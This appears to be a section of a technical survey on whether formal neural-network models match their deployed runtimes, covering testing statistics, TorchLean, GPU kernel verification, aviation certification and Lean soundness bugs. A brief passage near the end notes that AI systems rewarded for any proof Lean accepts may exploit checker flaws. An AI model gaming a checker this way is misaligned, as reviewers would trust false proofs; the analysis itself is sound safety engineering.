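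Some faults appear only after an earlier run, because compilers store translated code and sometimes reuse it when it no longer fits. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch case in which a compiled network kept using its old weights after new ones were loaded. Predictions recorded from such a network would disagree with a correct import of the new file. The paper's tool runs sequences of inputs and compares the results from an uncompiled network, a freshly compiled one, and a compiled one that has run before. It found 117 bugs in four frameworks, 35 of which depended on earlier runs. Anyone recording predictions for a test lemma can apply the same idea by starting a fresh process and repeating the first input at the end.

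Not every reported disagreement is a bug. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and Zhai, 2025) found that methods based on randomly altered networks produced many false alarms and that developers ignored most of the reports. A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) settles this by a vote among frameworks, but several frameworks can share a mistake. For an imported network, this is easier to decide because the formal model is supposed to describe the framework's behaviour, sensible or not.

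### What random inputs can guarantee

Suppose the two models disagree by more than ε on a proportion p of all inputs. The chance that N independent random inputs all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)^N. If 3,000 inputs show no disagreement, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. If only 16 inputs are tested and show none, the tester can say with the same confidence only that p is below 17%.

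Whether a test exposes the wrong threshold in the damaged line classifier depends on how the inputs are chosen. If each pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, about 1.7% of images give a y between 5 and 5.9, which exposes the error. Testing 100 of these random images leaves an 18% chance of missing it, and testing 300 leaves a 0.5% chance. Random black-and-white images never expose it, however many are tested.

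The guarantee therefore applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. Random noise is a poor substitute for camera images, because it may never activate a neuron that responds to a particular shape. The result also does not limit how large the difference can be on the remaining 0.1% of inputs, and it offers little protection against someone who searches for those inputs or hides a trigger in the weights.

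The 95% figure also requires fresh inputs. If a developer finds a mismatch, corrects the importer and runs the same 3,000 inputs again, the inputs are no longer independent of the program under test. The old inputs can still catch the same mistake if it returns.

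## Can proof replace the comparison of outputs?

No set of tests can cover every input and every order in which a processor's threads might run, but a proof can. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, re-examined 2,638 machine-written GPU routines that a public system had accepted after comparing a few outputs. Twelve stricter tests revealed errors in 39.5% of them that would be unacceptable at any tolerance. Some routines gave different results from run to run, and others returned an ordinary number where the correct answer was NaN. The stricter tests exposed these faults, but they too covered only the runs that took place.

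Researchers have used proof in two ways. Some run the formal model itself, so there is no separate framework to compare it with. Others keep the framework and prove that its parts compute the right functions.

### Certigrad

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, took the first approach with Certigrad, a training system written in Lean. They illustrate the method with softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose a programmer thinks its derivative is 1/(1 + e^x) and tries to prove this. Lean's rules for derivatives reduce the claim to

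1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)

which is true only at x = 0. The proof fails, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written. A test at x = 0 would have succeeded, because both sides are 1/2 there.

Selsam and colleagues proved Certigrad's main theorem, which is that the gradients the system estimates from random samples during training are correct on average. They used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on handwritten digits. Its performance was comparable to that of the same model in TensorFlow.

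The theorem is about real numbers, but the program runs in floating point. Selsam and colleagues also assumed standard facts of calculus as axioms, and they warn that a single false axiom could make any statement provable. The largest gap is in the matrix operations, which Certigrad runs in Eigen, a C++ library, for speed. Selsam and colleagues note that their theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations match the ones they proved correct. A dense layer is mostly a matrix product, so most of its computation is outside the proof.

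### TorchLean's definitions

TorchLean has the same aim but covers many more kinds of network, and it makes an array's shape part of its type. George and colleagues define a vector of length n as a function from n positions to numbers, and a matrix as a function from row positions to vectors. These definitions don't specify a storage order, so they can't contain an error that swaps rows and columns in memory, although a program that loads weights from a file still can.

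The types can catch mistakes that running the network would not. The compass network has four outputs, so a batch of its four test patterns gives a 4 × 4 table. If the code adds the four biases along the wrong axis of this table, a framework raises no error. But if a programmer writes the same step in Lean for any batch size B and any number of classes C, the wrong version fails the type check, because B and C may differ.

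TorchLean uses the same graph for execution and proof, and the values in that graph can be real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals. An interval theorem is therefore about the same graph that runs in float32.

The step from program to graph needs its own proof. George and colleagues prove that this step preserves the outputs for a simple class of programs that only compute predictions. They leave the proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

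### Two models of float32

Lean has built-in floating-point numbers, but it passes their operations to code outside its logic. It can compute 1 + 1 quickly, but its core has no definition from which to prove that the result is 2. George and colleagues therefore define float32 twice:

- IEEE32Exec describes every number bit by bit, including infinities and NaN. Lean can run it.
- FP32 computes each operation exactly on real numbers and then rounds. It leaves out infinities and NaN, and it is the easier of the two to use for proving error bounds.

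TorchLean proves that its two floating-point models, IEEE32Exec and FP32, agree on basic arithmetic, square roots, minimum and maximum, as long as no infinity or NaN occurs. A user can then run a network in IEEE32Exec and apply an error bound proved in FP32. For e^x, which the IEEE standard does not fix, TorchLean uses its own method, so the last digits may differ from those of a framework's library.

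A bit-level model can expose errors that do not appear in a model on real numbers. For the outputs 100 and 99, softmax should give the first class a probability of 0.731. A program that computes e^100 directly in float32 gets infinity, because the largest finite float32 number is about 3.4 × 10^38. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. Subtracting the larger output from both before applying e^x avoids this overflow, although on real numbers the two programs compute the same function.

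This kind of overflow is one of the cases in TorchLean's "bug zoo", a collection of small tests for errors that ordinary software does not catch. Other cases include an attention mask that lets a language model use later words, a normalisation layer in the wrong state, and a GPU routine whose padding does not match the definition.

### What runs when TorchLean runs fast

IEEE32Exec is very slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one training stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. For larger networks, TorchLean can instead use Lean's built-in floats or GPU routines, whose compiled code Lean does not inspect, according to TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*.

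George and colleagues state this missing link as an explicit assumption. A theorem about the deployed network can assume that the runtime's float32 operations match IEEE32Exec, with separate clauses for addition, multiplication and ReLU. They do not prove this assumption for any processor. A theorem about a dense layer on a GPU also needs assumptions about the order of additions and about fused multiply-adds. A routine that uses TensorFloat-32 would violate the IEEE32Exec assumption.

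FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention one block at a time, is a good example of what remains open. Attention is the central operator of most language models. George and colleagues prove that FlashAttention and ordinary attention are the same function, but the theorem compares two Lean definitions, and the definition of FlashAttention leaves out how the work is divided into blocks. George and colleagues check TorchLean's GPU routine for FlashAttention by comparing outputs.

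### Imported networks and experiments

TorchLean can import weights and graphs from PyTorch for networks trained elsewhere, and it can generate PyTorch code from its own graphs. An imported network still needs something like Brucker and Stell's test lemmas, for the same reasons as one imported into Isabelle.

The networks in TorchLean's verification experiments are small. One is a digit classifier with 64 inputs, ten outputs, no hidden layer and 650 parameters. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of them, Lean's checker confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 per input could alter the predicted class.

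Another experiment used 30 queries about a fully connected digit classifier, in the format of the VNN-COMP competition:

| Method | Where it ran | Properties established | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.05 |
| linear bounds (CROWN) | Lean | 6 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with imported settings | Lean | 6 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN | external, CPU | 13 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN | external, GPU | 13 | 7.67 |

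External results become TorchLean results only after Lean has replayed the bounds step by step, so the complicated external verifier does not have to be trusted. George and colleagues call the Lean rows "Lean-verified", but the program computed these bounds with Lean's built-in 64-bit floats for speed. The six positive results therefore depend on arithmetic that Lean's core cannot check. A Python script also converted the ONNX files beforehand, which reintroduces the export step that TorchLean otherwise avoids.

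TorchLean can also run GPT-style language models, image generators and other modern networks. These examples show that the definitions are usable, but they don't prove anything about the models' behaviour. TorchLean's current package page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes an added component, FloatLib, for choosing a number format and proving bounds on the rounding error.

### Generating C code

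Another way to run a formal model is to translate it into C. Generators such as ACETONE do this for trained feedforward networks and produce code simple enough for engineers to calculate its longest possible running time. A dense layer becomes two loops:

```
for (i = 0; i < n_out; i++) {
    float s = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < n_in; j++)
        s += W[i][j] * x[j];
    y[i] = s;
}
```

The source code fixes the order of additions, so a formal float32 model can follow it exactly. The compiler must not rearrange the sum or fuse the multiplication with the addition unless the model does the same. A verified compiler such as CompCert, which is proved to preserve a program's behaviour, can extend the guarantee to the machine code.

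This loop starts with the bias, which avoids the rounding error that TensorFlow's usual order produces for the NOR network on the input (1, 1). A developer who deploys the C program needs no proof about TensorFlow, but any test results from TensorFlow come from a slightly different program. The developer therefore has to compare the two programs, as Valot and colleagues did for their helicopter networks.

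Most generators come without a proof that their output is correct. SONNX's small set of verified operators is an exception.

### Proving what a GPU routine computes

The second approach leaves the network in its framework and verifies the programs that do the arithmetic. Most routines for NVIDIA GPUs pass through PTX, a low-level language that NVIDIA's software translates into machine code. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) defines in Lean what a PTX program can do.

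The main difficulty is that thousands of threads share memory, and what one thread reads can depend on when another writes. Koska and colleagues first treat each thread as a program that receives arbitrary values whenever it reads memory, which makes its behaviour predictable. They then keep only the combinations of values that NVIDIA's memory rules allow. A routine is correct if every remaining combination that lets all threads finish gives the specified result.

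This statement would be trivially true if a mistake in the rules excluded every combination. Koska and colleagues therefore also construct a valid run for every permitted launch. Where NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, they allow more behaviours rather than fewer, so a misreading is more likely to block a proof than to let a faulty routine pass.

They verified nine PTX programs with 454 instructions in total, including matrix products, FlashAttention and a small layer that sends each input to one of two sub-networks. The proofs are 34,034 lines long, or about 75 lines per instruction. Language models can write such proofs, and Lean checks them, so nobody has to read them. But a reviewer must still trust the 2,629 lines that define PTX's behaviour.

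The PTX programs are hand-written, which makes them easier to analyse than compiler output. Koska and colleagues also treat all floating-point numbers as real numbers, so even a routine that added thousands of terms in 16 bits would count as correct.

### TensorLean

TensorLean, from Columbia University and the company CertiK, starts from unmodified source code and allows for rounding. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that a developer writes a specification in Lean using PyTorch's operator names. TensorLean compiles the routine to PTX and tries to prove four properties.

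A hypothetical, badly written routine for the NOR network shows why all four matter. Two threads share one sum, which starts at the bias, 2.27. Each thread reads the sum, adds its own weight times its input, and writes the result back.

- **No data races.** On the input (0, 1), both threads may read 2.27 before either writes. One adds 0 and writes 2.27, and the other adds −4.61 and writes −2.34. If the first thread writes last, the sum is 2.27 and the network answers 1 instead of 0.
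- **Termination.** Every thread finishes. A routine can hang if one thread waits for another that never arrives.
- **Correct output.** The result is within a stated tolerance of the specification.
- **No other changes.** The routine leaves the rest of memory alone. If it returned the right sums but overwrote the next layer's weights, a comparison of its own outputs would not reveal the fault.

For the third property, TensorLean first proves that the routine's formula equals the specification on real numbers, so the formula itself contributes no error. It then bounds the rounding error.

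The researchers checked 149 routine instances, including every routine in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4 and in DeepGEMM, a library of matrix products. TensorLean proved 83 correct, and the other 66 revealed 38 bugs. Of these bugs, 23 were in FlashAttention, which had 56 of its 102 instances pass all four checks. The specifications were 10,278 lines long, compared with 151,285 lines of source code.

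The most common bugs were memory access errors (19) and numerical errors (13), followed by data races (7). Some bugs belong to several categories. Only three were errors in the algorithm. A theorem about FlashAttention's definition, such as TorchLean's, can't expose any of these bugs because it isn't about this code.

One of the data races, in FlashAttention-4, had never appeared in 17,760 test runs. If those runs were independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the race affects fewer than about one run in 5,900. This is the strongest argument here for proof over testing, because better test inputs may not help when a fault depends on timing.

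Two of the bugs were miscompilations, which a check of the source code alone would miss. Such errors can be hard to trigger. Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues (2026) studied frameworks for writing GPU routines as operations on blocks of an array, and describe compiler bugs that are closely tied to input shapes, number formats and hardware.

TensorLean's results cover individual routines that large language models use, but not whole networks. The results also don't cover how a dense layer is usually computed. On NVIDIA hardware, TensorFlow and PyTorch normally compute matrix products with the cuBLAS library, whose source code NVIDIA does not publish.

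### Rewritten, compiled and distributed networks

Before any routine runs, a framework may rewrite the network's graph to make it faster. For example, a compiler might replace ReLU(ax) with a·ReLU(x). This is valid for a ≥ 0, but for a = −1 and x = 2 the first expression is 0 and the second is −2. SuperTensor-lean, a Lean project, cites a study that found 84 bugs of this general kind in widely used compilers, 49 of which developers confirmed. SuperTensor-lean requires each rewrite rule to include a proof that both sides are equal for all inputs, so nobody can add the ReLU rule without the condition a ≥ 0.

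The guarantee from such a proof depends on the kind of number it assumes. A rewrite proved correct for real numbers, such as a change in the order of additions, keeps the network's formula mathematically equivalent but may change how its results are rounded.

Other tools compare the finished programs without relying on the rewrite rules. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues present Volta, a checker that can compare a GPU routine optimised by a person, a language model or a compiler with another version of it. Volta works automatically, whereas Koska and colleagues need a proof for each routine. However, Koska and colleagues point out that Volta requires the routine's control flow and memory accesses not to depend on the data.

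Large models add another step, because developers split them across many processors. Suppose two processors share the NOR layer, one for each input, and both add the bias to their part of the sum. The bias then counts twice:

| Input | Correct sum | Sum with the bias added twice |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.27 | 4.55 |
| (0, 1) | −2.34 | −0.06 |
| (1, 0) | −2.46 | −0.18 |
| (1, 1) | −7.07 | −4.80 |

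All four signs are still correct, so a test that compares only the network's answers would miss the error. A tool that compares formulas finds it because one formula contains b and the other 2b. TrainVerify uses this kind of comparison to check how developers divide a model's training among processors. It has handled models with hundreds of billions of parameters, by far the largest of any method in this section, but its proofs do not cover rounding or bugs inside the GPU routines.

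### Machine-checked rounding bounds

Researchers have also proved rounding bounds inside proof assistants. The Coq library Flocq treats the set of numbers a format can represent separately from the rule for rounding to them. George and colleagues used Flocq to model FP32. Another Coq library, LAProof, contains machine-checked bounds for inner products and matrix products, including versions with fused multiply-adds. Its developers also verified a C function that multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector.

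Machine-checked bounds remove the risk of hand-calculation mistakes, but they are still worst-case bounds and grow just as quickly in deep networks. They apply to a framework's matrix routine only if someone shows that the routine meets their conditions, such as float32 accuracy in every step.

### One dense layer, both ways

Suppose a user wants to know that the NOR network answers 0 whenever both inputs are between 0.9 and 1.

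With TorchLean, the user defines a layer with two inputs and one output and loads the three numbers. For intervals, TorchLean writes the weight matrix as W⁺ − W⁻, where neither part contains a negative number. If the inputs lie between l and u, the weighted sums lie between

W⁺l − W⁻u + b and W⁺u − W⁻l + b

Both NOR weights are negative, so W⁺ is 0 and the sum lies between −7.069 and −6.134. Rounding in float32 can change the sum by at most 2.1 × 10^−6, so the answer is 0 throughout the region. The user can then run the same graph in IEEE32Exec, which gives −7.0688739 for (1, 1) when it computes the product before adding the bias.

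Two of Koska and colleagues' GPU routines can together do the same calculation. One multiplies matrices and assigns a thread to each output. With the four NOR inputs as a 4 × 2 matrix and the weights as a 2 × 1 matrix, it uses four threads. The thread for (1, 1) starts at 0, adds one product at a time, and reaches −4.73 and then −9.34. The proof shows that after k steps, the running total is the sum of the first k products. The other routine computes αx + β for every element x of a list, so setting α = 1 and β = 2.27 adds the bias. The two routines have a total of 60 instructions and 3,000 lines of proof, which cover matrices and lists of any size.

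In Koska and colleagues' model, the result for (1, 1) is the exact sum, while a GPU would return the rounded sum. TensorLean's method would allow for this difference with any tolerance above 2.1 × 10^−6. Both proofs concern only what the routine computes, so the user still needs the interval argument to show that the network answers 0 for inputs between 0.9 and 1.

The user would have to trust the following:

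| | Running the Lean definition | Verifying the GPU routine |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | the import of the weights | the copying of the weights into GPU memory |
| Meaning | the definition of the layer | the specification of the routine and the definition of PTX |
| Arithmetic | nothing more in IEEE32Exec; a match with the hardware if built-in floats or a GPU are in use | float32's closeness to real arithmetic (Koska and colleagues), or the rounding model (TensorLean) |
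| Other software | Lean's compiler and runtime | the translation from PTX to machine code, and the framework that calls the routine |
| Hardware | the processor | the graphics processor |
| Proof checking | Lean's core | Lean's core, and perhaps the automatic solvers that TensorLean uses |

### How far to trust Lean's core

Both approaches depend on the program that checks Lean's proofs, and this program has had bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs, which can let the program accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such weaknesses.

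Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers and a command that runs a finished proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, checked by Lean's official core, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking procedure. Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in Lean's compiler, so the developers also made a version in Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Koska and colleagues used the Lean version that introduced the new command, so readers can use it to recheck their proofs. For a neural network, an error in the specification or the import is now more likely than a false theorem.

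### What still has to be compared

A specification is useful only if it describes what the framework is supposed to compute. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reduces the amount of hand-written specification by automatically translating both a PyTorch program and a GPU routine into Lean. TorchLean supplies the meaning of PyTorch's operators, so Lean can check a proof that the two translations agree. If the translation of the PyTorch program contains a mistake, the proof can still succeed, but for a different program. No one can prove that translation correct, because PyTorch has no formal semantics to check it against.

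*LARK* (2026), which also concerns machine-written GPU routines, lists exact arithmetic and the accuracy of its Lean description of the PyTorch module among its unproved premises. To check the description, a program evaluates it in 64-bit arithmetic on random inputs and compares the results with PyTorch's outputs. *LARK* calls this "evidence, not proof". An Isabelle test lemma provides the same kind of evidence, but uses a fixed file instead of random inputs.

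## What is an equivalence check worth as evidence of safety?

An equivalence check supports a safety claim only as one premise of a longer argument. Suppose an engineer has proved a property of the formal model f and wants to conclude that it also holds for r, the network as the runtime computes it. Let D be the set of inputs that the proof covers. The premises are:

1. **Proof with slack:** f(x) ≥ c + s for every x in D.
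2. **Agreement:** f(x) and r(x) differ by at most ε for every x in D that the runtime accepts.
3. **Enough slack:** s ≥ ε.
4. **Right inputs:** every input that occurs in use belongs to D.

It follows that r(x) ≥ c on every input in use. For a classifier, the slack takes the form of a margin above 2ε.

A verifier or proof assistant produces the proof, and comparing s with ε is trivial. Whether the inputs belong to D depends on cameras, sensors and preprocessing outside the network. The equivalence check has to establish that the formally specified network agrees with the trained model, and recorded test outputs establish this only for the inputs tested.

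### A robustness proof that does not carry over

Take a network with one input that answers "stop" when its output is positive. The formal model is

f(x) = 2 − 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55)

A test image gives x = 0.5, and the engineer wants the answer to stay the same if x changes by up to 0.1. Since f falls as x grows, its smallest value between 0.4 and 0.6 is f(0.6) = 0.7. The formal model's answer is therefore "stop" throughout the region, with a slack of 0.7.

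But the importer misread a weight, and the trained model has 20 in front of the ReLU:

| x | Formal model | Deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (test image) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

A comparison on the test image succeeds with a tolerance of 0.000001, and the slack is 0.7, which is 700,000 times as large. But the deployed network no longer outputs "stop" once x exceeds about 0.591. The safety argument needs to compare the slack with the largest difference between the two networks over the whole region, which is 0.9, rather than with a tolerance checked only on a list of inputs.

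A limit on how fast the outputs can change would extend a test result to nearby inputs. Here f changes by at most 4 per unit of x and r by at most 22, so their difference changes by at most 26. Agreement at x = 0.5 therefore guarantees only that f and r differ by at most about 2.6 at x = 0.6, which is too weak. Tests 0.05 apart would be close enough, but for an image with 784 pixels, even two test values per pixel would require 2^784 tests. Brucker and Stell include a theory of such limits, called Lipschitz continuity. The limit for r still has to come from the trained weights, read independently of the importer.

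### When agreement on a list is enough

Some requirements cover only a finite list of inputs, such as "the average error on these 4,288 samples is at most 0.07". For these requirements, it is enough to check that the specified network and the trained model agree on the same samples.

Valot and colleagues base their certification method for helicopter networks on this kind of requirement. The designer sets a limit for each measure of accuracy, and the trained model has to beat it by some margin. The engineer converts that margin into the largest allowed difference between the trained model and the program on the aircraft. For the weight estimator, the average absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so changing every output by at most 0.017 can't push the average over the limit.

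The tightest requirement concerned R², which measures how much of the variation in the true values a model explains. The estimator reached 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, and Valot and colleagues calculated an allowed difference of 0.008:

| Number format | Largest difference on the samples | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| float32, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
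| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes |
| FP16 | 0.003 | yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no |

The allowed difference of 0.008 is too large because its formula uses the trained model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the model is off by +1 on one sample and −1 on another. Its average signed error is 0, so the formula gives an increase in mean squared error of only ε². But if the aircraft's program adds ε to the first output and subtracts ε from the second, the mean squared error grows from 1 to (1 + ε)², an increase of 2ε + ε². Using the average absolute error reduces the allowed difference to about 0.003. Float32 still passes easily, but FP16 is too close to this limit to tell whether it passes.

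Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the differences only on test inputs. They suggest proving a bound on the differences in future, or at least on the probability that they exceed the allowed amount. Comparing two programs doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a tester can use far more inputs than the labelled test set contains.

### The trusted base

A typical chain relies on at least six parts:

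| Part | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | well-formedness proofs and test lemmas for each network | no general proof that it reads files correctly |
| Proof checker | long use, and independent checkers in Lean's case | soundness bugs |
| Code generator | tests of the generated program; proofs for a few operators | its settings, and the compiler that follows it |
| Recorded predictions | the file, and notes on how someone produced it | no proof that they came from the right network and software version |
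| Runtime | tests; proofs for some GPU routines | closed-source libraries and changes between releases |
| Hardware | the maker's tests and established design rules | faults in an individual chip |

DO-254 contains the design rules for aircraft hardware, and DO-178C contains those for aircraft software. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the draft aviation standard for machine learning, builds on both, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks. A presentation by the drafting committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), classes graphics processors and memory as "random hardware", presumably meaning that engineers estimate how often they fail.

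Aviation also has a procedure, called tool qualification, for deciding which software tools need evidence of their own. The guidance for it, DO-330, distinguishes tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as a C code generator, from tools that could fail to detect one, such as a proof assistant that only checks a design.

How much evidence a tool needs depends on whether anyone checks its output. According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such verification. By the same reasoning, an importer checked only with a few test lemmas would still need qualification, because the lemmas don't verify every weight and operator. An independent program that compared all the weights and operators with the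 saved file would come much closer to making qualification unnecessary.

Valot and colleagues had no qualified exporter or code generator for their ONNX files. They note that it is unclear whether a converted network is equivalent to the original unless there is tool qualification, enough experience in service or a review of both versions.

### What "checked in Lean" establishes

People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

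Lean had several such flaws in the summer of 2026. Its 22 July release notes (Lean, 2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the core, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

A more serious bug emerged three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a fault in how the core handled certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to the post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The notes for the corrected version of Lean (2026) say that the exploit worked even with comparator,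 the recommended program for checking untrusted proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar got past it by exploiting an unrelated bug. In another case, since fixed in Lean, nanoda and the core both accepted the same false proof.

The code around the core can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The error came from a low-level function that extracts part of a text, not from the core.

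These exploits needed specially constructed proofs. An engineer proving a bound on a weighted sum is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The risk is higher with proofs from an AI system rewarded for anything Lean accepts, so a reviewer should run those through several checkers.

A sound checker can't establish that a theorem means what its title suggests. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The post also discusses 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

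Definitions can also be long. Axiom's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those.

A misstated theorem about a neural network can be trivially true. Suppose an engineer swaps two limits and writes "for every x with 0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.4, the network outputs 'stop'". No number satisfies the condition, so the theorem holds for every network. Lean or Isabelle would accept a correct proof of it.

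According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that a proof exists. A proof about a network is much weaker evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. In the "stop" example, the robustness theorem was provable only because the definition was wrong, and with the correct weight of 20 the theorem is false. A reviewer therefore has to read the input region, the required output and the operator definitions, and find out how the weights got into the formal definition.

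### What standards and regulators ask

According to Brucker and Stell, the railway standard EN 50128 and the Common Criteria require both a formal specification and the ability to trace requirements to test cases run on the implementation, so a proof about a formal model would not be enough. "Require" is a little strong for formal specifications in EN 50128, whose 2011 edition lists formal methods as "highly recommended" at its highest levels. The highest level of the Common Criteria is called "formally verified design and tested". Neither standard specifies how closely a trained network must match its formal model.

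The aviation guidance is more specific. Under the ED-324 draft, the main aim when implementing a network is "semantics preservation", according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023). The program on the final hardware has to preserve the meaning of the trained model. Valot and colleagues consider the objectives open to interpretation and describe three ways to meet them:

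| Approach | What the engineer shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verification | the deployed program meets every requirement itself | running all the tests again on the target computer |
| Exact replication | both programs return identical bits | reproducing one framework version down to its rounding |
| Approximate replication | the outputs differ by at most ε | a trained model that beats its requirements by enough |

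If the trained model only just meets a requirement, the worst-case argument allows no difference between the model and its replica. Approximate replication is then not enough, so the engineer has to replicate the model exactly or repeat the verification. Valot and colleagues report that an earlier attempt at bit-accurate replication took considerable effort.

Even exact replication only matches the aircraft's program to the training framework, so a theorem about real numbers still needs a rounding bound.

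EASA's interim guidance allows for approximation. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write that developers must show that converting a trained model for use on the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour. Any later change of hardware or software platform requires an analysis of which checks to repeat. They add that engineers can't verify fidelity to the trained model on separate software or hardware components and must assess it after integration.

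The US regulator, the FAA, objects that the draft standard focuses on the development process instead of the deployed product. It wants evidence that the deployed system itself meets its requirements, so the transfer from a formal model matters less. The FAA's first agreement on how to certify a neural network was for a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose it because a wrong suggestion would have minor consequences.

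None of the new European rules was final in early December 2026:

- **ED-324 / ARP6983** is still a draft. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee has missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment, and will exclude functions at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.
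- **EASA's first proposed rules** appeared in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March. The agency had not yet published its responses in September, as Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.
- **EASA's concept paper**, which contains the interim guidance, has a proposed third issue from June 2026 that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

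### Ordinary evidence or false confidence?

Safety engineering widely relies on test-based agreement as evidence. Aviation developers, for example, usually test the compiled program on the target computer rather than prove the compiler correct, and regulators accept this. The helicopter results also look reassuring. To exceed even the corrected limit of 0.003, an unseen input would have to cause a difference about 4,000 times the largest one observed in float32, and ordinary rounding is unlikely to cause one that large.

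But measuring how much of a neural network the tests exercise doesn't help a tester decide when to stop. Developers of ordinary software usually add tests until they have covered all of the code. In a neural network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

On the other hand, a proof about the wrong network can give false confidence. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that verifiers should ideally analyse the actual program, or that someone should prove that guarantees about the verified network extend to its implementation. The danger is greatest when a team tests the deployed network less because it has a proof. In the "stop" example, the robustness proof would seem to make tests near x = 0.6 unnecessary, but those tests would have exposed the wrong weight. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker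 who controls the weights can also hide a difference on purpose.

The objection rules out treating a test tolerance as a bound for every input. It is much weaker when the tests are used only to show that the importer read the right weights and operators. A rounding bound can then supply ε for the whole region. The conclusion still depends on the tests having caught every import mistake, but testing each layer makes that a reasonable assumption for a small dense network. For a large network with closed-source GPU routines, usable bounds are rarely available, and engineers need to test the deployed system directly, whatever they have proved about the formal model.

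### What no equivalence check covers

A perfect match (ε = 0) would not show that the specification is right. The ACAS Xu property for an aircraft directly ahead and closing in rules out the advice "clear of conflict", but doesn't restrict which way to turn. A network that always advised the more dangerous turn would satisfy the property, and so would an exact copy of that network.

The check doesn't cover the training data either. If someone labelled many images of 7s as 1s, the trained model may learn the mistake, and a faithful formal model will reproduce it. EASA therefore has separate objectives for checking that data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled.

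The check also does not cover behaviour that nobody has specified. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition, so researchers often state properties for small regions around known examples. A photograph of a snow-covered road sign may fall outside all of these regions. An equivalence proof could show that both networks give the same answer for the photograph, but someone would still have to decide what the answer should be.
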